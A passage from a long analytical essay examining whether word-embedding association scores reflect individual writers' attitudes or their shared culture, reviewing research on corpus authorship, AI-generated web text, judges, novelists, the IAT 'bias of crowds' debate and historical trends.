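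The argument cannot explain the effects of the procedure on the score. Its third premise is that a score adds only arithmetic to the texts and therefore reflects the writers' selection and standpoint. But the arithmetic can add a pattern of its own. The randomly ordered words of the scrambled Wikipedia no longer expressed any writer's views, yet the embeddings still made some pairs more similar than others. When a researcher replaces "masculine" with "man", or whitens the vectors, the text stays the same, so any change in the score cannot reflect a change in anyone's perceptions.

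How often Twitter users in a city write distinctively Black names partly reflects who lives there, but it does not show whether those users think well or badly of Black Americans. The Black share of an area's population accounted for more than half of the variation in how often the names appeared. The WEAT scores in that study probably reflected the local population more than the writers' attitudes, which is the reverse of what the author-perception argument would predict.

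## Whose views does a corpus contain?

Most of the corpora described so far contain text from thousands or millions of people, and an association score pools all of it. Whether the score describes most of these writers or only a few depends on who they are and how much each wrote. The author-perception argument, however, assumes that a corpus's writers share a view.

### Who writes the usual corpora

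Paid journalists and their editors wrote most of the text behind the Google News embedding, so nurses' own words appear mainly as quotations. Wikipedia's writers are volunteers, and surveys have repeatedly found that most are men. On social media, a small share of users write most of the posts. A news article often has a byline, but a web crawl usually stores a page's address and text without the writer's sex, country or class.

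The sites in a crawl still give some idea of who the writers are. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. They ranked websites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-linked sites. In August 2026, the lowest 99% of sites held 70.5% of the pages. These included the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Universities, national news outlets, government bodies and established companies were mostly in the middle ranks, which held 26.7%. A web crawl therefore contains a lot of writing by small businesses, which may describe people in ways they think will attract customers.

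People no longer write all of this text themselves. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of the pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or revised. The share was 27.5% among the least-linked sites and 11.6% among the most-linked, and overall it had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The researchers used programs that detect AI writing and corrected for the programs' errors, partly by checking how often the programs flagged pages from before 2022, when little AI text existed.

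Newspapers now publish some AI-generated text too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. A detector flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated, more often in small local outlets. A manual check of 200 flagged articles found no disclosure of AI use in 96.5% of them, so researchers can't rely on labels to remove such articles.

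Model-generated text does not express an author's perceptions in the ordinary sense. Someone may request, approve and publish a text without any view on whether a nurse in it should be "she". The pronoun depends on the model's training, including post-training, which made OLMo 3 write about women more often. If text from such models makes up more of the web, "she" could appear near "engineer" more often even if nobody's opinion of engineers has changed.

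The 24% includes pages that a person wrote and a model revised, so it is not the share of words without a human author. It has little bearing on most of the results so far, which come from older embeddings trained on text from before 2022. It matters more for anyone who collects a new corpus today and wants to treat it as a record of what people think.

### Men's and women's word associations

Even if researchers can't identify the writers of a corpus, they can study which living people's word associations its embedding resembles. In *Word embeddings are biased. But whose bias are they reflecting?*, Petreski and Hashim (2022) compared the Google News embedding with men's and women's answers in a word association game. The answers came from the Small World of Words project, in which people see a cue word and give the first three words that come to mind. For example, one man answered "conquer",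 "division" and "math" for "divide", and one woman answered "time", "lullaby" and "tea" for "sleep".

Petreski and Hashim kept 37,645 participants aged roughly 24 to 47, of whom 63% were women. For each person, they calculated the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the cues and their answers. The mean was 0.2588 for men and 0.2620 for women. Petreski and Hashim concluded that the embedding mainly reflects a male worldview, because men's answers were closer to the cues.

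The gap of 0.0032 is tiny, at about 0.06 standard deviations (the standard deviation within each sex is about 0.054). If the distances follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would be closer to the embedding than a randomly chosen woman about 52% of the time. The gap is statistically significant (p < 0.001) because the sample is so large.

Even the direction of the difference is uncertain. Petreski and Hashim report a higher mean distance for women, but they write that men's distances were higher when they describe a second test, which reshuffled the participants' sexes at random. An average distance of 0.26 would also imply an average cosine of 0.74, which seems far too high for loose associations such as "sleep" and "tea". One possible explanation is that the published figures are cosines, not distances, in which case women's answers would be the closer ones.

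Even a clearer result would be hard to interpret as evidence of a worldview. The measure partly captures how conventional people's answers are, because someone who answers "dog" to "cat" will be close to almost any embedding, while someone who answers with a private memory will be far from all of them. The cues also cover the whole vocabulary, so the result does not show whose stereotypes about women or men the embedding contains. Petreski and Hashim call the study preliminary and note that they did not control for education or native language.

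### Tracing a score to its documents

A more direct approach is to find out which documents produce a score. In principle, a researcher could delete one article, train the embedding again and see how much the score changes, but repeating this for every article in a large corpus would take far too long. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, found a shortcut for GloVe:

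1. Subtract the article's co-occurrence counts from the counts for the whole corpus.
2. Estimate how far this would move the vectors of the WEAT words that appear in the article, treating the other parts of the embedding as fixed.
3. Calculate the WEAT effect size with the moved vectors. The original effect size minus this one is the article's contribution.

They applied the method to *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, using a WEAT that measures how strongly an embedding associates men with science and women with the arts. The effect size was 1.14. To check the estimates, they removed sets of articles and retrained the embedding. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones (r² of at least 0.985).

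Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the association, 0.07% of the total, reversed it. Removing articles at random usually made no significant difference. The articles that strengthened the association most included obituaries of male scientists and a report headlined "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", which listed almost only men. Those that weakened it included interviews with female doctors and scientists.

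The reversal is better evidence that the WEAT is fragile than that a few journalists were responsible for the association. The WEAT gives every word on a list equal weight, however rare it is, and a few articles can change a rare word's vector a lot. "Astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words on their lists, and many of the 50 most influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers".

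Some influential articles contained none of the science or arts words on the lists, only synonyms. A search for articles that mention both "he" and "physics" would have missed them. On a smaller corpus, Simple English Wikipedia, Brunet and colleagues compared their method with one based on positive PMI. Removing the ten articles that their method ranked highest lowered the effect size by 40%, while removing the PMI method's top ten lowered it by 4%.

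*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (McGovern, 2021) proposes using these contributions as weights, by analogy with historians' source criticism. It reduces counts from documents that raise the WEAT score and increases counts from documents that lower it. On Simple English Wikipedia, this cut the effect size from 0.577 to 0.461 for science and the arts, and from 1.04 to 0.964 for musical instruments and weapons.

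Both reductions are small, and McGovern did not test whether they were statistically significant. Brunet and colleagues had found effect sizes of 0.957 and 0.108 for the same two tests on a copy of the same encyclopedia, so the two studies' starting scores differ by much more than the method changed either score.

The comparison with historians is also misleading. Historians judge a document by its origins, whereas McGovern's weights depend only on how the document affects the score. An accurate obituary of a male astronomer counts as less reliable because it links a man with astronomy. The weights may help an engineer who wants a less stereotyped embedding, but they can't show whose views the corpus contains.

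### Averages and individual writers

Suppose that two corpora each contain equal amounts of text from 100 people, and each person has a score for how strongly their writing associates nursing with women. In the first corpus, everyone makes a weak association and scores 0.2. In the second, 10 people make a very strong association and score 2.0, while the other 90 make none and score zero. The mean is 0.2 in both. The standard deviation would distinguish them, since it is 0 in the first corpus and 0.6 in the second, but a researcher can calculate it only with a separate score for each writer.

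The problem is worse when some people write more than others. If the ten high scorers in the second corpus wrote as much as the other 90 combined, an average weighted by the amount of text would rise from 0.2 to 1.0, even though no writer's score had changed. Real association scores also give more weight to people who write more, though they are not simple averages of writers' scores.

Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, developed a program that scores writers separately. It starts all of a website user's posts with a code word unique to that user. It then continues training BERT, an existing language model, on the posts, so that each code word gets a vector that reflects the words it appears with. To score a user, the program compares the code word with two lists of words, using the formula that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied to occupations such as "nurse". To test significance,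 it randomly reassigns the words to the two lists 2,000 times.

Bento and colleagues first tried this on Twitter accounts, half of them human and half run by language models. Given one account of each kind, a score that compared words about scams and finance with words about daily life would rank them correctly about 96% of the time. The method can detect large differences in writing between accounts, though these are differences in topic and style more than in attitude.

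They then scored 2,082 users of Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. The average score was 1.33 for racial slurs compared with neutral terms and 1.32 for gender slurs compared with respectful ones, but only 0.26 for violence compared with peace. The forum's users clearly have a distinctive vocabulary, but the results are much less informative about individuals than they were supposed to be. For each of the seven pairs of word lists, either practically every user had a significant score or practically none did, and it would be surprising if 2,082 people were so alike.

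One likely reason is that the dataset has only about five sentences per user. Training also pulls each user's vector towards the average of the words in their posts, and people on the same forum share much of their vocabulary. The scores may therefore mostly describe the forum. Running the same word lists on an ordinary forum would show how much of each score comes from the method.

Bento and colleagues also plot users whose scores moved towards the slurs as they posted more, and describe this as consistent with radicalisation. But they chose the users whose scores moved fastest, so the plots do not show what happened to typical users.

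### Judges' opinions and judges' behaviour

Scoring each writer separately helps in studying attitudes only if people's writing reveals what they think. The best test compares the scores with something the writers did. In *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024) did this for judges on the US circuit courts, which are federal appeals courts where panels of three judges review lower courts' decisions.

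They trained separate GloVe embeddings on each judge's majority opinions. In each embedding, they subtracted the average vector of ten female words from that of ten male words, and the average vector of ten family words from that of ten career words. The score is the cosine between these two differences. It is near 1 if the judge's writing links men with careers and women with families, and near 0 if it makes no such link. To make the scores more stable, they trained 25 embeddings per judge on random samples of the judge's sentences and took the median score.

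Even so, the method needs a lot of text. Ash and colleagues tested whether each judge's embeddings could tell common male first names from female ones, and the embeddings of judges who had written little often failed. They therefore kept only the 139 judges with at least 1.5 million words, out of about 1,000 who had served since 1890. Almost all of the 139 had positive scores, and the average was 0.186. Women and younger judges tended to have lower scores.

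Courts assign cases to panels roughly at random, so within a given court and year, judges with high scores hear similar cases to judges with low scores. The table shows how behaviour differed when a judge's score was one standard deviation higher. The figures are adjusted for each judge's sex, age group, religion, law school and the party of the president who appointed them, among other things. The last column uses scores calculated without the text of gender-related cases.

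| Outcome | Average | Change with a higher score | Change when scores omit gender-related cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting against expanding women's rights | 60.6% | +4.1 points | +4.6 points |
| Voting to reverse a female lower-court judge, relative to a male one | 15.7% for women, 18.0% for men | +1.0 point | +0.9 points |
| Assigning the majority opinion to a woman | 38.3% | −1.7 points | −1.6 points |
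| Citing at least one opinion by a woman | 38.3% | −1.0 point | −0.5 points |

The voting result is the strongest. The citation result is weak and is no longer significant when the scores omit gender-related cases. Judges with low scores reversed women's decisions less often than men's, while judges with high scores reversed both at similar rates. Either the high scorers were too hard on women or the low scorers were too hard on men, and Ash and colleagues say they can't tell which without an independent measure of how good the original decisions were.

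The scores could also reflect something other than attitudes to gender. Judges with high scores also voted more conservatively in other divisive cases, such as those on campaign finance, though the effect was about two-thirds as large. Controlling for those votes did not change the result for gender-related cases. Law clerks often help draft opinions, but controlling for the share of female clerks did not change that result either.

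The facts of the cases are harder to rule out as an explanation. A judge who served when few women had paid jobs would have had more occasion to write about men at work and wives at home. Ash and colleagues accept that the scores may partly reflect such facts, but their results for votes, reversals and assignments held up when they compared judges who had served in similar courts and periods. If the scores reflected only the facts of old cases, we would have little reason to expect them to predict which colleague a judge asks to write an opinion. The results are therefore good evidence that the scores contain some information about the judges themselves, although a difference of one or two points is far too small to predict how any one judge will treat a colleague.

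### Male and female novelists

Fiction gives writers more freedom than law does. *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018) analysed about 104,000 books, mostly from university libraries. A program found the named characters and collected the words attached to each one, such as their actions, adjectives and possessions. Female characters received only a quarter to a third of this description in books by men, while the division was much closer to equal in books by women. This gap between male and female authors hardly changed in two centuries.

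The share of books by women varied a great deal over the period, which affects any score based on such a corpus. A library with more novels by men will contain fewer descriptions of women, so more of its words will appear near "he". PMI corrects for how often "he" and "she" appear overall, but it can't supply the missing descriptions.

Male and female writers differed less in the words they associated with each gender. Underwood and colleagues trained a program to guess a character's gender from the words attached to that character, leaving out obvious clues such as "girlhood". The program was about 2.5 percentage points more accurate for characters in books by men, who apparently draw the differences between the sexes more sharply. But both groups used words such as "heart", "mind" and "spirits" more often for female characters.

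The program predicted the author's gender from the description of a single character with 57.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Each character had only about 54 words of description, so a whole novel would probably reveal more. Still, even when two groups of writers differ clearly, a text can be very weak evidence about any one writer.

### Mentioning an association without endorsing it

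Even with unlimited text from one person, counting words would not isolate that person's own associations. Writers also quote people they disagree with, report facts they regret and criticise beliefs they reject, and the program counts these passages in the same way as the rest.

A hypothetical judge writes 20 passages that put women near words for home and family. In 15 of them, she quotes an employer who refused to promote mothers, and then rules against him. All 20 passages raise her score, even though she rejected the stereotype in 15 of them. Ash and colleagues partly deal with this by recalculating the scores without gender-related cases, where such quotations are most likely. Fiction has no equivalent remedy for novelists who give a character contemptuous thoughts about women in order to expose him. Underwood and colleagues leave dialogue out of their main count of description, but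 the count still includes narration from such a character's point of view.

The error can also go the other way. The article that lowered the *New York Times* score second most was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". It reports on women's lower pay and recognition in astronomy, yet it makes the newspaper look less biased because it puts female words near "astronomy". A complaint that programming is full of men, like the rant in the earlier example, would have the opposite effect. Two writers who object equally to the same inequality can therefore move a score in opposite directions, depending on which sex they name.

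News reports pose a similar problem. The journalist who listed the academy's 60 new members was an informant, in Shapiro and Markoff's terms. The list strengthened the association between men and science, but it records whom the academy chose and reveals very little about what the journalist thought of female scientists.

Writers also choose words for their effect on readers, as in the leaflet that tries to recruit men into nursing. A majority opinion on a three-judge panel needs a second vote, so its author may soften a view or add an argument to keep a colleague's support. A business may use gendered language because its competitors do.

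A researcher could resolve many of these cases by reading the passages, which is often practical with direct counts. The median judge in Ash and colleagues' study wrote only 38 sentences containing both a female word and a family word, so a researcher could read them all in an afternoon and note who was speaking. But 38 sentences are too few for a precise score, so Ash and colleagues used embeddings. These rely on indirect links between words, which a researcher can't check by reading the passages.

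## Do associations belong to individuals or to their culture?

A judge who quotes an employer's stereotype in order to reject it knows that stereotype well, as does almost everyone who grew up hearing it. If people's writing reflects this knowledge as well as their own opinions, an association score may describe their culture better than it describes any individual writer. Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about the same problem in the IAT, the timed sorting test that inspired the WEAT.

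### Knowing a stereotype and endorsing it

Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, proposed an environmental association model, in which IAT scores reflect the associations people have encountered, whether or not they agree with them. Someone who sorts faster when White names share a button with pleasant words may simply have seen White people paired with good things, and Black people with bad things, more often than the reverse.

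In all three of their studies, IAT scores did not correlate with stated attitudes. In the second, stated attitudes predicted behaviour but IAT scores did not. In the third, exposing participants to new associations changed their IAT scores but not their stated attitudes. The third result matters most because the researchers controlled what participants saw. The missing correlation is weaker evidence. The first study tested attitudes to flowers and insects in 43 students and then in another 28, and samples of that size would usually miss a modest correlation.

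Karpinski and Hilton also reinterpreted a finding by the test's inventors. Korean American participants favoured Korean names over Japanese ones, Japanese American participants did the opposite, and both preferences were stronger in people more immersed in Asian culture. Immersion exposes people to more of a culture's associations, but it may also make them fonder of their own group, so the finding is consistent with both explanations.

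Arkes and Tetlock (2004) made a similar case about race. They asked in their title whether Jesse Jackson, the Black civil-rights leader, would "fail" the IAT, since he too knows the stereotypes about Black Americans. Olson and Fazio (2004) thought the test measures personal attitudes but mixes them with "extrapersonal" associations, which people know about but don't use in their own judgements. They tried to remove these by changing the procedure, for example by labelling the buttons "I like" and "I don't like" instead of "pleasant" and "unpleasant". Nosek and Hansen (2008), in *Personalizing the Implicit Association Test Increases Explicit Evaluation of Target Concepts*, objected that the new version encourages people to judge each group deliberately, which an implicit test is supposed to avoid.

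Knowing that a group has been treated unjustly may be enough to produce a negative score. Uhlmann, Brescoll and Paluck (2006) found that linking a new group with mistreatment made people's automatic responses to it more negative. "Oppressed" is an unpleasant word even to someone who sides with the oppressed. Association scores from text have the same problem when the list of unpleasant words includes "jail", because writing that objects to a group's imprisonment can also link the group with that word.

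Nosek and Hansen, in *The associations in our heads belong to us* (2008), tested the cultural account on 158 samples with 107,709 people in total, on topics ranging from race to peanuts and shellfish. They asked people how they themselves felt about, say, Black and White Americans, and how they thought the average person or American society felt. IAT scores correlated with people's perceptions of the culture, but people's own stated attitudes accounted for the relationship. Among people with the same attitudes of their own, those who thought society strongly favoured White Americans did not have more pro-White scores than others, although they should have if the IAT measured cultural knowledge.

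Participants also disagreed about what their culture thinks. In one sample, they rated how much more warmly the average person feels towards White than Black Americans, on a scale from −8 to 8. These ratings varied more (standard deviation 2.14) than participants' ratings of their own feelings (1.89).

These results count strongly against the idea that the IAT measures what people think others believe. They are weaker evidence against Karpinski and Hilton's model, which is about what people have been exposed to. A person may see hundreds of news items about Black men and crime without being able to report how many, and Nosek and Hansen themselves suggest that people have no introspective access to associations they pick up from a culture. Comparing individuals also can't detect an influence that affects everyone equally. If a culture added 0.3 to every score in a sample, the average would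 rise by 0.3 and the correlations would stay the same.

Still, people's implicit responses differ in ways that relate to their behavior. In a 1995 study by Fazio and colleagues, participants' implicit responses to Black faces were related to how friendly and interested the participants seemed when talking to a Black experimenter. A score that reflected only a shared culture would not predict such differences.

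Nosek and Hansen also argue that an association belongs to the person who has it, wherever they learned it. For example, a committed egalitarian may catch herself assuming that a Hispanic job applicant is unqualified. They consider the association hers because it is in her mind and influences what she does. On this view, an association can both come from a culture and belong to a person, so evidence about where people learned it does not show that they lack the attitude.

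### The bias of crowds

Individuals' IAT scores are surprisingly unstable for a measure of attitudes. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* describes a study in which people took a race IAT twice, two months apart. Their scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.44, compared with 0.88 for their stated racial preferences, but the group's average hardly changed.

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg built a theory on such findings in *The Bias of Crowds* (2017). They were also puzzled that young children have the same average scores as adults, although individual scores change within weeks. Another puzzle is that people's scores correlate only weakly with their own discriminatory behaviour. *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* (Galvan and Payne, 2024) reports correlations of 0.14 to 0.24, which account for 2% to 6% of the variation. Regional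 averages are much more closely related to racial gaps in school achievement, health and police shootings.

The theory is that a score reflects how easily an association comes to mind during the test, which depends on both the person and their surroundings. Averaging over many people cancels out most of the differences between them and leaves the effect of the surroundings they share. Payne and Hannay (2021) concluded that implicit bias is how systemic racism is reflected in people's minds.

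Much of the evidence concerns slavery. In the slides *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, Payne reports that the share of a place's population enslaved in 1860 correlates with its average implicit bias today at 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states. Present-day poverty, segregation and social mobility statistically explain part of the link. But Galvan and Payne add that where a larger share of the population was enslaved, White residents have more pro-White scores than White people elsewhere, while Black residents have less pro-White scores than Black people elsewhere. So a place does not give everyone who lives there the same association, although Black and White residents of a segregated county may have different surroundings.

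Connor and Evers (2020) replied in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* that all these puzzles would also arise if implicit bias were an ordinary personal trait that the tests measure badly. Averaging reduces random error, so averages are more stable and more predictive than individual scores.

A small calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose that lasting differences between universities account for a share b of the variation in scores, lasting differences between students at the same university account for a share p, and the rest is random. If n students at each university take the test twice, the expected correlations between the two occasions are

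individual students: b + p

university averages: (b + p/n) / [b + (1 − b)/n]

With b = 0.02, p = 0.23 and n = 100, the correlation is 0.25 for students and 0.75 for universities. The inputs are invented, but the resulting correlations are close to the 0.25 and 0.72 found across 18 real university campuses. Differences between campuses can therefore be very small compared with differences between individual scores and still make campus averages stable.

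If the campuses did not differ, b would be 0 and both correlations would be 0.23. This matches an earlier test in which Payne's team randomly reassigned the students to new groups and found that the group averages were no more stable than individual scores.

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, accept this reasoning about averages. The remaining disagreement is about where the 2% comes from. It could come from the place, for example if students pass a Confederate monument on their way to class, or from the people, if some universities attract students with more bias. The formula is the same in both cases.

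Connor and Evers tried to show that the stability of campus averages comes from individual students. When they removed the highest scorers from campuses with high averages and the lowest scorers from campuses with low averages, the averages became less stable. But Payne and colleagues point out that students who pass a campus monument every day would be more likely to score high, so removing them would also remove part of the campus's effect.

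In another analysis, Connor and Evers grouped scores from Project Implicit, a website where anyone can take an IAT, by day of the week. Average bias was highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays. The pattern was extremely stable (r = 0.95), though the day accounted for only about 0.01% of the variation in individual scores. They thought it absurd to conclude that implicit bias is a feature of days of the week. Payne and colleagues replied that the pattern could be important if discrimination also varied by day. Neither argument rules out the simpler explanation that different kinds of people visit the website on Sundays.

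People who move offer a better test. *County-to-county migration is associated with county-level racial bias in the United States* cites evidence that people's bias does not change significantly in the first few months after they move. If surroundings affected bias mainly by bringing associations to mind, moving should change people's bias fairly quickly. The study proposes instead that people absorb a region's bias and take it with them when they leave, which would make the association both cultural and personal.

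*Legacies of Hate* examined counties' histories of Ku Klux Klan activity and found results contrary to the theory's predictions. The researchers considered whether this could be explained by who chooses to visit Project Implicit, but partly replicated the results with a survey that does not depend on such volunteers.

Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) used statistical models to separate people's associations from their ability to respond accurately, in six datasets with 2,036 people who each took a test twice. Accuracy was fairly stable between the two tests, but the associations were not. The researchers conclude that associations either depend on context or are stable but hard to measure, which is consistent with both sides of the dispute.

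An association score from a large corpus is also an average over many people. It can be stable because the writers share a culture or because the same kinds of people keep writing that sort of text. Averaging also does not correct systematic errors. In the regional study of tweets, averaging five embeddings for each area made the scores more stable but did not remove the apparent effect of name frequency.

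### The same associations across languages and ages

If associations belong to a culture, people's IAT scores should differ between cultures in the same way as their texts do. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) tested this in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*. The more strongly a language's embeddings linked men with careers and women with families, the stronger its speakers' associations of the same kind tended to be on the IAT.

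This is much better evidence of a connection between text and minds than a match in a single language, because the text scores also predict where the IAT results are stronger or weaker. It does not show that people learned the associations from text, since people in a country where few women have paid jobs will see this for themselves and also write about it. Countries with related languages often have similar histories, so 25 languages provide fewer than 25 independent comparisons.

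Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, compared texts by and for people of different ages. They trained a separate embedding on each of seven English-language corpora, totalling over 65 million words, and ran four WEATs on each. The tests measured whether women were linked with home, the arts, reading and good things, and men with work, science, maths and bad things. The table gives the average effect size across all four tests and the result for home and work. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

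| Corpus | All four associations | Home and work |
|---|---|---|
| Children talking to parents | 0.61* | 0.69 |
| Parents talking to children | 0.44* | −0.13 |
| Children's books | 0.76* | 1.05* |
| Children's films and television | 0.27 | 0.97* |
| Adults' telephone conversations | 1.02* | 1.07* |
| Adults' books | 0.67* | 1.09* |
| Adults' films and television | 0.32 | 0.69 |

The average across all the corpora was 0.57, and 24 of the 28 individual results were in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the associations are widespread, but weaker evidence that they are equally strong everywhere. Charlesworth and colleagues found no significant difference between the child and adult corpora, but their estimate of the difference was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.51, so the adult corpora could have much stronger associations.

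The children's speech is the most direct evidence on whether an association has to be a personal attitude. The children were on average not quite three years old, and few of them can have had opinions about women's careers. They were much more likely describing their own homes. The female words included "mommy", and the home words included "baby" and "house". In Shapiro and Markoff's terms, a child who says that mommy is in the house is an informant about one mother, so even calling the association a stereotype may be an overstatement.

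The parents' speech in the same conversations showed no link between women and home, which is some evidence against the idea that the children learned the link from what their parents said to them. However, the difference between the children's 0.69 and the parents' −0.13 could be due to chance. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that mothers at home with a child may mention work and home equally often in connection with both parents.

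An association does not always disadvantage a group. In the good–bad test, the corpora linked women with good things more than they did men, by an average of 0.53. Psychologists have often found the same preference in surveys and IATs.

Charlesworth and colleagues treat these scores as measures of society, not of individual minds, and they consider the debate over whether embeddings resemble human memory irrelevant. That is reasonable for their question, but it means their results cannot show how an association gets from a society into a person or back.

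### Nine associations out of ten

Lynott and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from text in 2012, stating in their study's title that the IAT "reflects shallow linguistic environment and not deep personal attitudes". Apsel and Jones reach a similar conclusion in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models* (2025), where they list the 2012 study among earlier ones that found human implicit biases in direct co-occurrence.

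Apsel and Jones repeated Caliskan and colleagues' ten WEATs without embeddings. They counted co-occurrences within five words in a sample of English web text (67.2 million words after cleaning). For direct co-occurrence, they replaced the cosine in the WEAT formula with positive PMI. For indirect co-occurrence, they listed the words with the highest PMI for each of the two words being compared, then added up the PMI values of the words on both lists. The table gives the effect sizes, again with asterisks for significant results.

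| Groups or topics compared | Attributes | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.02* | 1.39* |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.37* | 1.31* |
| White and Black names, first list | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.92* | 0.91* |
| White and Black names, second list | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.82* | 0.54 |
| White and Black names, second list | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 0.63* | −0.18 |
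| Male and female names | Career, family | 1.67* | 1.40* |
| Maths and the arts | Male, female | 1.20* | 0.45 |
| Science and the arts | Male, female | 1.33* | 0.25 |
| Mental and physical illness | Temporary, permanent | 0.34 | 1.71* |
| Young and old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.88* | 0.56 |

Nine of the ten associations were significant in direct co-occurrence and five in indirect co-occurrence. These counts could easily have been eight and six, because the direct result for age was only just significant (p = 0.047) and the indirect result for the second list of names only just missed significance (p = 0.059). The broader finding that most of these associations are present in simple counts of nearby words is more secure.

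Apsel and Jones also examined what produced each score. Men's names appeared about equally often near career and family words, so the association came from women's names, which appeared less often near career words and more often near family words. This agrees with Bailey and colleagues' finding that associations with personality traits came mostly from the words for women. Words for both mental and physical illness appeared more often near "permanent" words than "temporary" ones. Only indirect co-occurrence linked mental illness with "temporary". Apsel and Jones suggest that people may find it less acceptable to call mental illness unstable directly, but this is only a guess because each list had just six illness words.

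The results for race are harder to interpret. In the first test, both White and Black names appeared more often near pleasant words than unpleasant ones, and the score came from a wider gap for White names. But White names also had higher scores with the unpleasant words, which would be odd if writers simply viewed White people more favourably. This could happen if many of the Black names were rare in this corpus. Positive PMI is zero for any two words that never appear together, and a very rare name will never appear near most of the words on either list. Its average scores for both lists, and the gap between them, would then be close to zero. Apsel and Jones did not control for name frequency, so this could account for part of the result.

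In their abstract, Apsel and Jones conclude that the results support theories in which implicit biases reflect patterns in the environment "rather than personal attitudes". But the results would be much the same if the biases were personal attitudes. If many writers held negative attitudes towards a group, they would mention its members near unpleasant words, and those pairings would appear in direct co-occurrence too. Apsel and Jones did not measure anyone's attitudes, exposure to text or IAT scores, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

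The first row of the table is a good counterexample because it shows that a preference can be in the environment and in people's own attitudes at the same time. The text links flowers with pleasant words, but people also like flowers more than insects, as Karpinski and Hilton note from surveys that ask them, and most people did not need to read about wasps to dislike them.

The difference between direct and indirect co-occurrence doesn't show whether associations belong to individuals or to their culture either, because both are features of text. It does matter for how people could learn an association, since someone who notices only which words appear together could pick up nine of the ten without tracking longer chains of words. Apsel and Jones end with a more careful version of their conclusion, that a person or a program could acquire biased associations from a culture without holding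 biased attitudes. Their results support the claim that this is possible, but experiments that change what people see, like Karpinski and Hilton's third study, are better evidence that it happens. Galvan and Payne cite a meta-analysis of more than 200 such studies, in which the effects were replicable but small.

### Text as evidence of shared meaning

Psychologists usually use language to measure bias in people's minds, by presenting a word or statement and recording the response. In *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) argue that bias also exists in language itself, because people communicate through shared meanings. Their case for using text therefore does not depend on what any individual thinks. A regional IAT average only combines individuals' scores, whereas an embedding measures a community's language directly, even when everyone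 in the community has died.

Durrheim and colleagues give the example of a British government policy that "unaccompanied asylum seeking children" should receive the services and support they need. They read it as expressing sympathy for the children while also raising doubts about asylum seekers. An official could write the phrase without having these doubts, and readers could still pick them up because of how other people have used the words. If so, the doubts are part of what the phrase means in that community, and a survey of the official's opinions would miss them.

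No single writer controls what a word suggests to readers, so a score based on many texts can reveal more than the sum of the writers' opinions. This answers part of the argument that word co-occurrence measures only the writers' perceptions. Durrheim and colleagues do not claim that the score reveals what each person thinks. In their account, individuals repeat the biases in their language but can also use language to reject some of them and to side with others who do the same.

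In Durrheim and colleagues' embedding of South African newspaper articles, the 20 words closest to "foreigners" concerned violence, xenophobia, citizenship, migration and the law, and did not include words such as "travel" or "food". They see this as a biased use of the word. But people mostly use "xenophobia" to condemn hostility to foreigners, and some of the violence may have been violence against them. It is hard to tell from these words whether the papers were spreading a stereotype of foreigners as dangerous, reporting attacks on them, or both.

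Associations can also be more or less widely shared. When the psychologist Patricia Devine asked people in 1989 to list the cultural stereotype of Black Americans, no characteristic appeared on everyone's list, and most appeared on between 20% and 50% of the lists, according to Nosek and Hansen. An embedding gives each word one position, however many people in the community would recognise the association.

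## Can a trend in old texts be read as a change in society?

It is hard to check whether a change in association scores reflects a change in society. Researchers can't give a questionnaire or an IAT to people who died in 1910, and for most of the past, text is the only large record of how people described women, immigrants or the poor. This lack of other data is also why it is tempting to treat the scores as a measure of social change.

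Garg and colleagues read trends in their historical embeddings as changes in society. Between the 1960s and 1990, adjectives for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", moved slightly away from men and towards women. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910, but "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. Garg and colleagues caution that writing from 1910 may not completely reflect popular attitudes at the time. They reply that the scores track census data, which suggests that the embeddings contain meaningful patterns despite the limits of the text. They concede that this check is also limited, because workforce shares don't fully capture what people associate with a gender or an ethnic group.

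The check is also weaker for trends than for differences between occupations. Nurses can score closer to women than engineers do in every decade, even if the scores don't track how either job changed. Garg and colleagues plotted the average score alongside women's average share of the same occupations, and the two lines are close. But with only nine decades to compare, almost anything that rose steadily after 1950 would fit well.

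The comparison with attitudes had to rely on a few old surveys. In studies published in 1933, 1951 and 1969, Princeton undergraduates picked the traits they thought typical of Chinese people. Traits that students picked more often in 1969 than in 1933 also tended to move closer to Chinese surnames in the embeddings (r² = 0.472). This is a better test because it compares one change with another. However, the published figures imply that it used only about 12 traits, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation (r) is roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The respondents were also young men at an elite university, who may have had more in common with people who wrote books than most Americans did.

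### Two hundred years of English books

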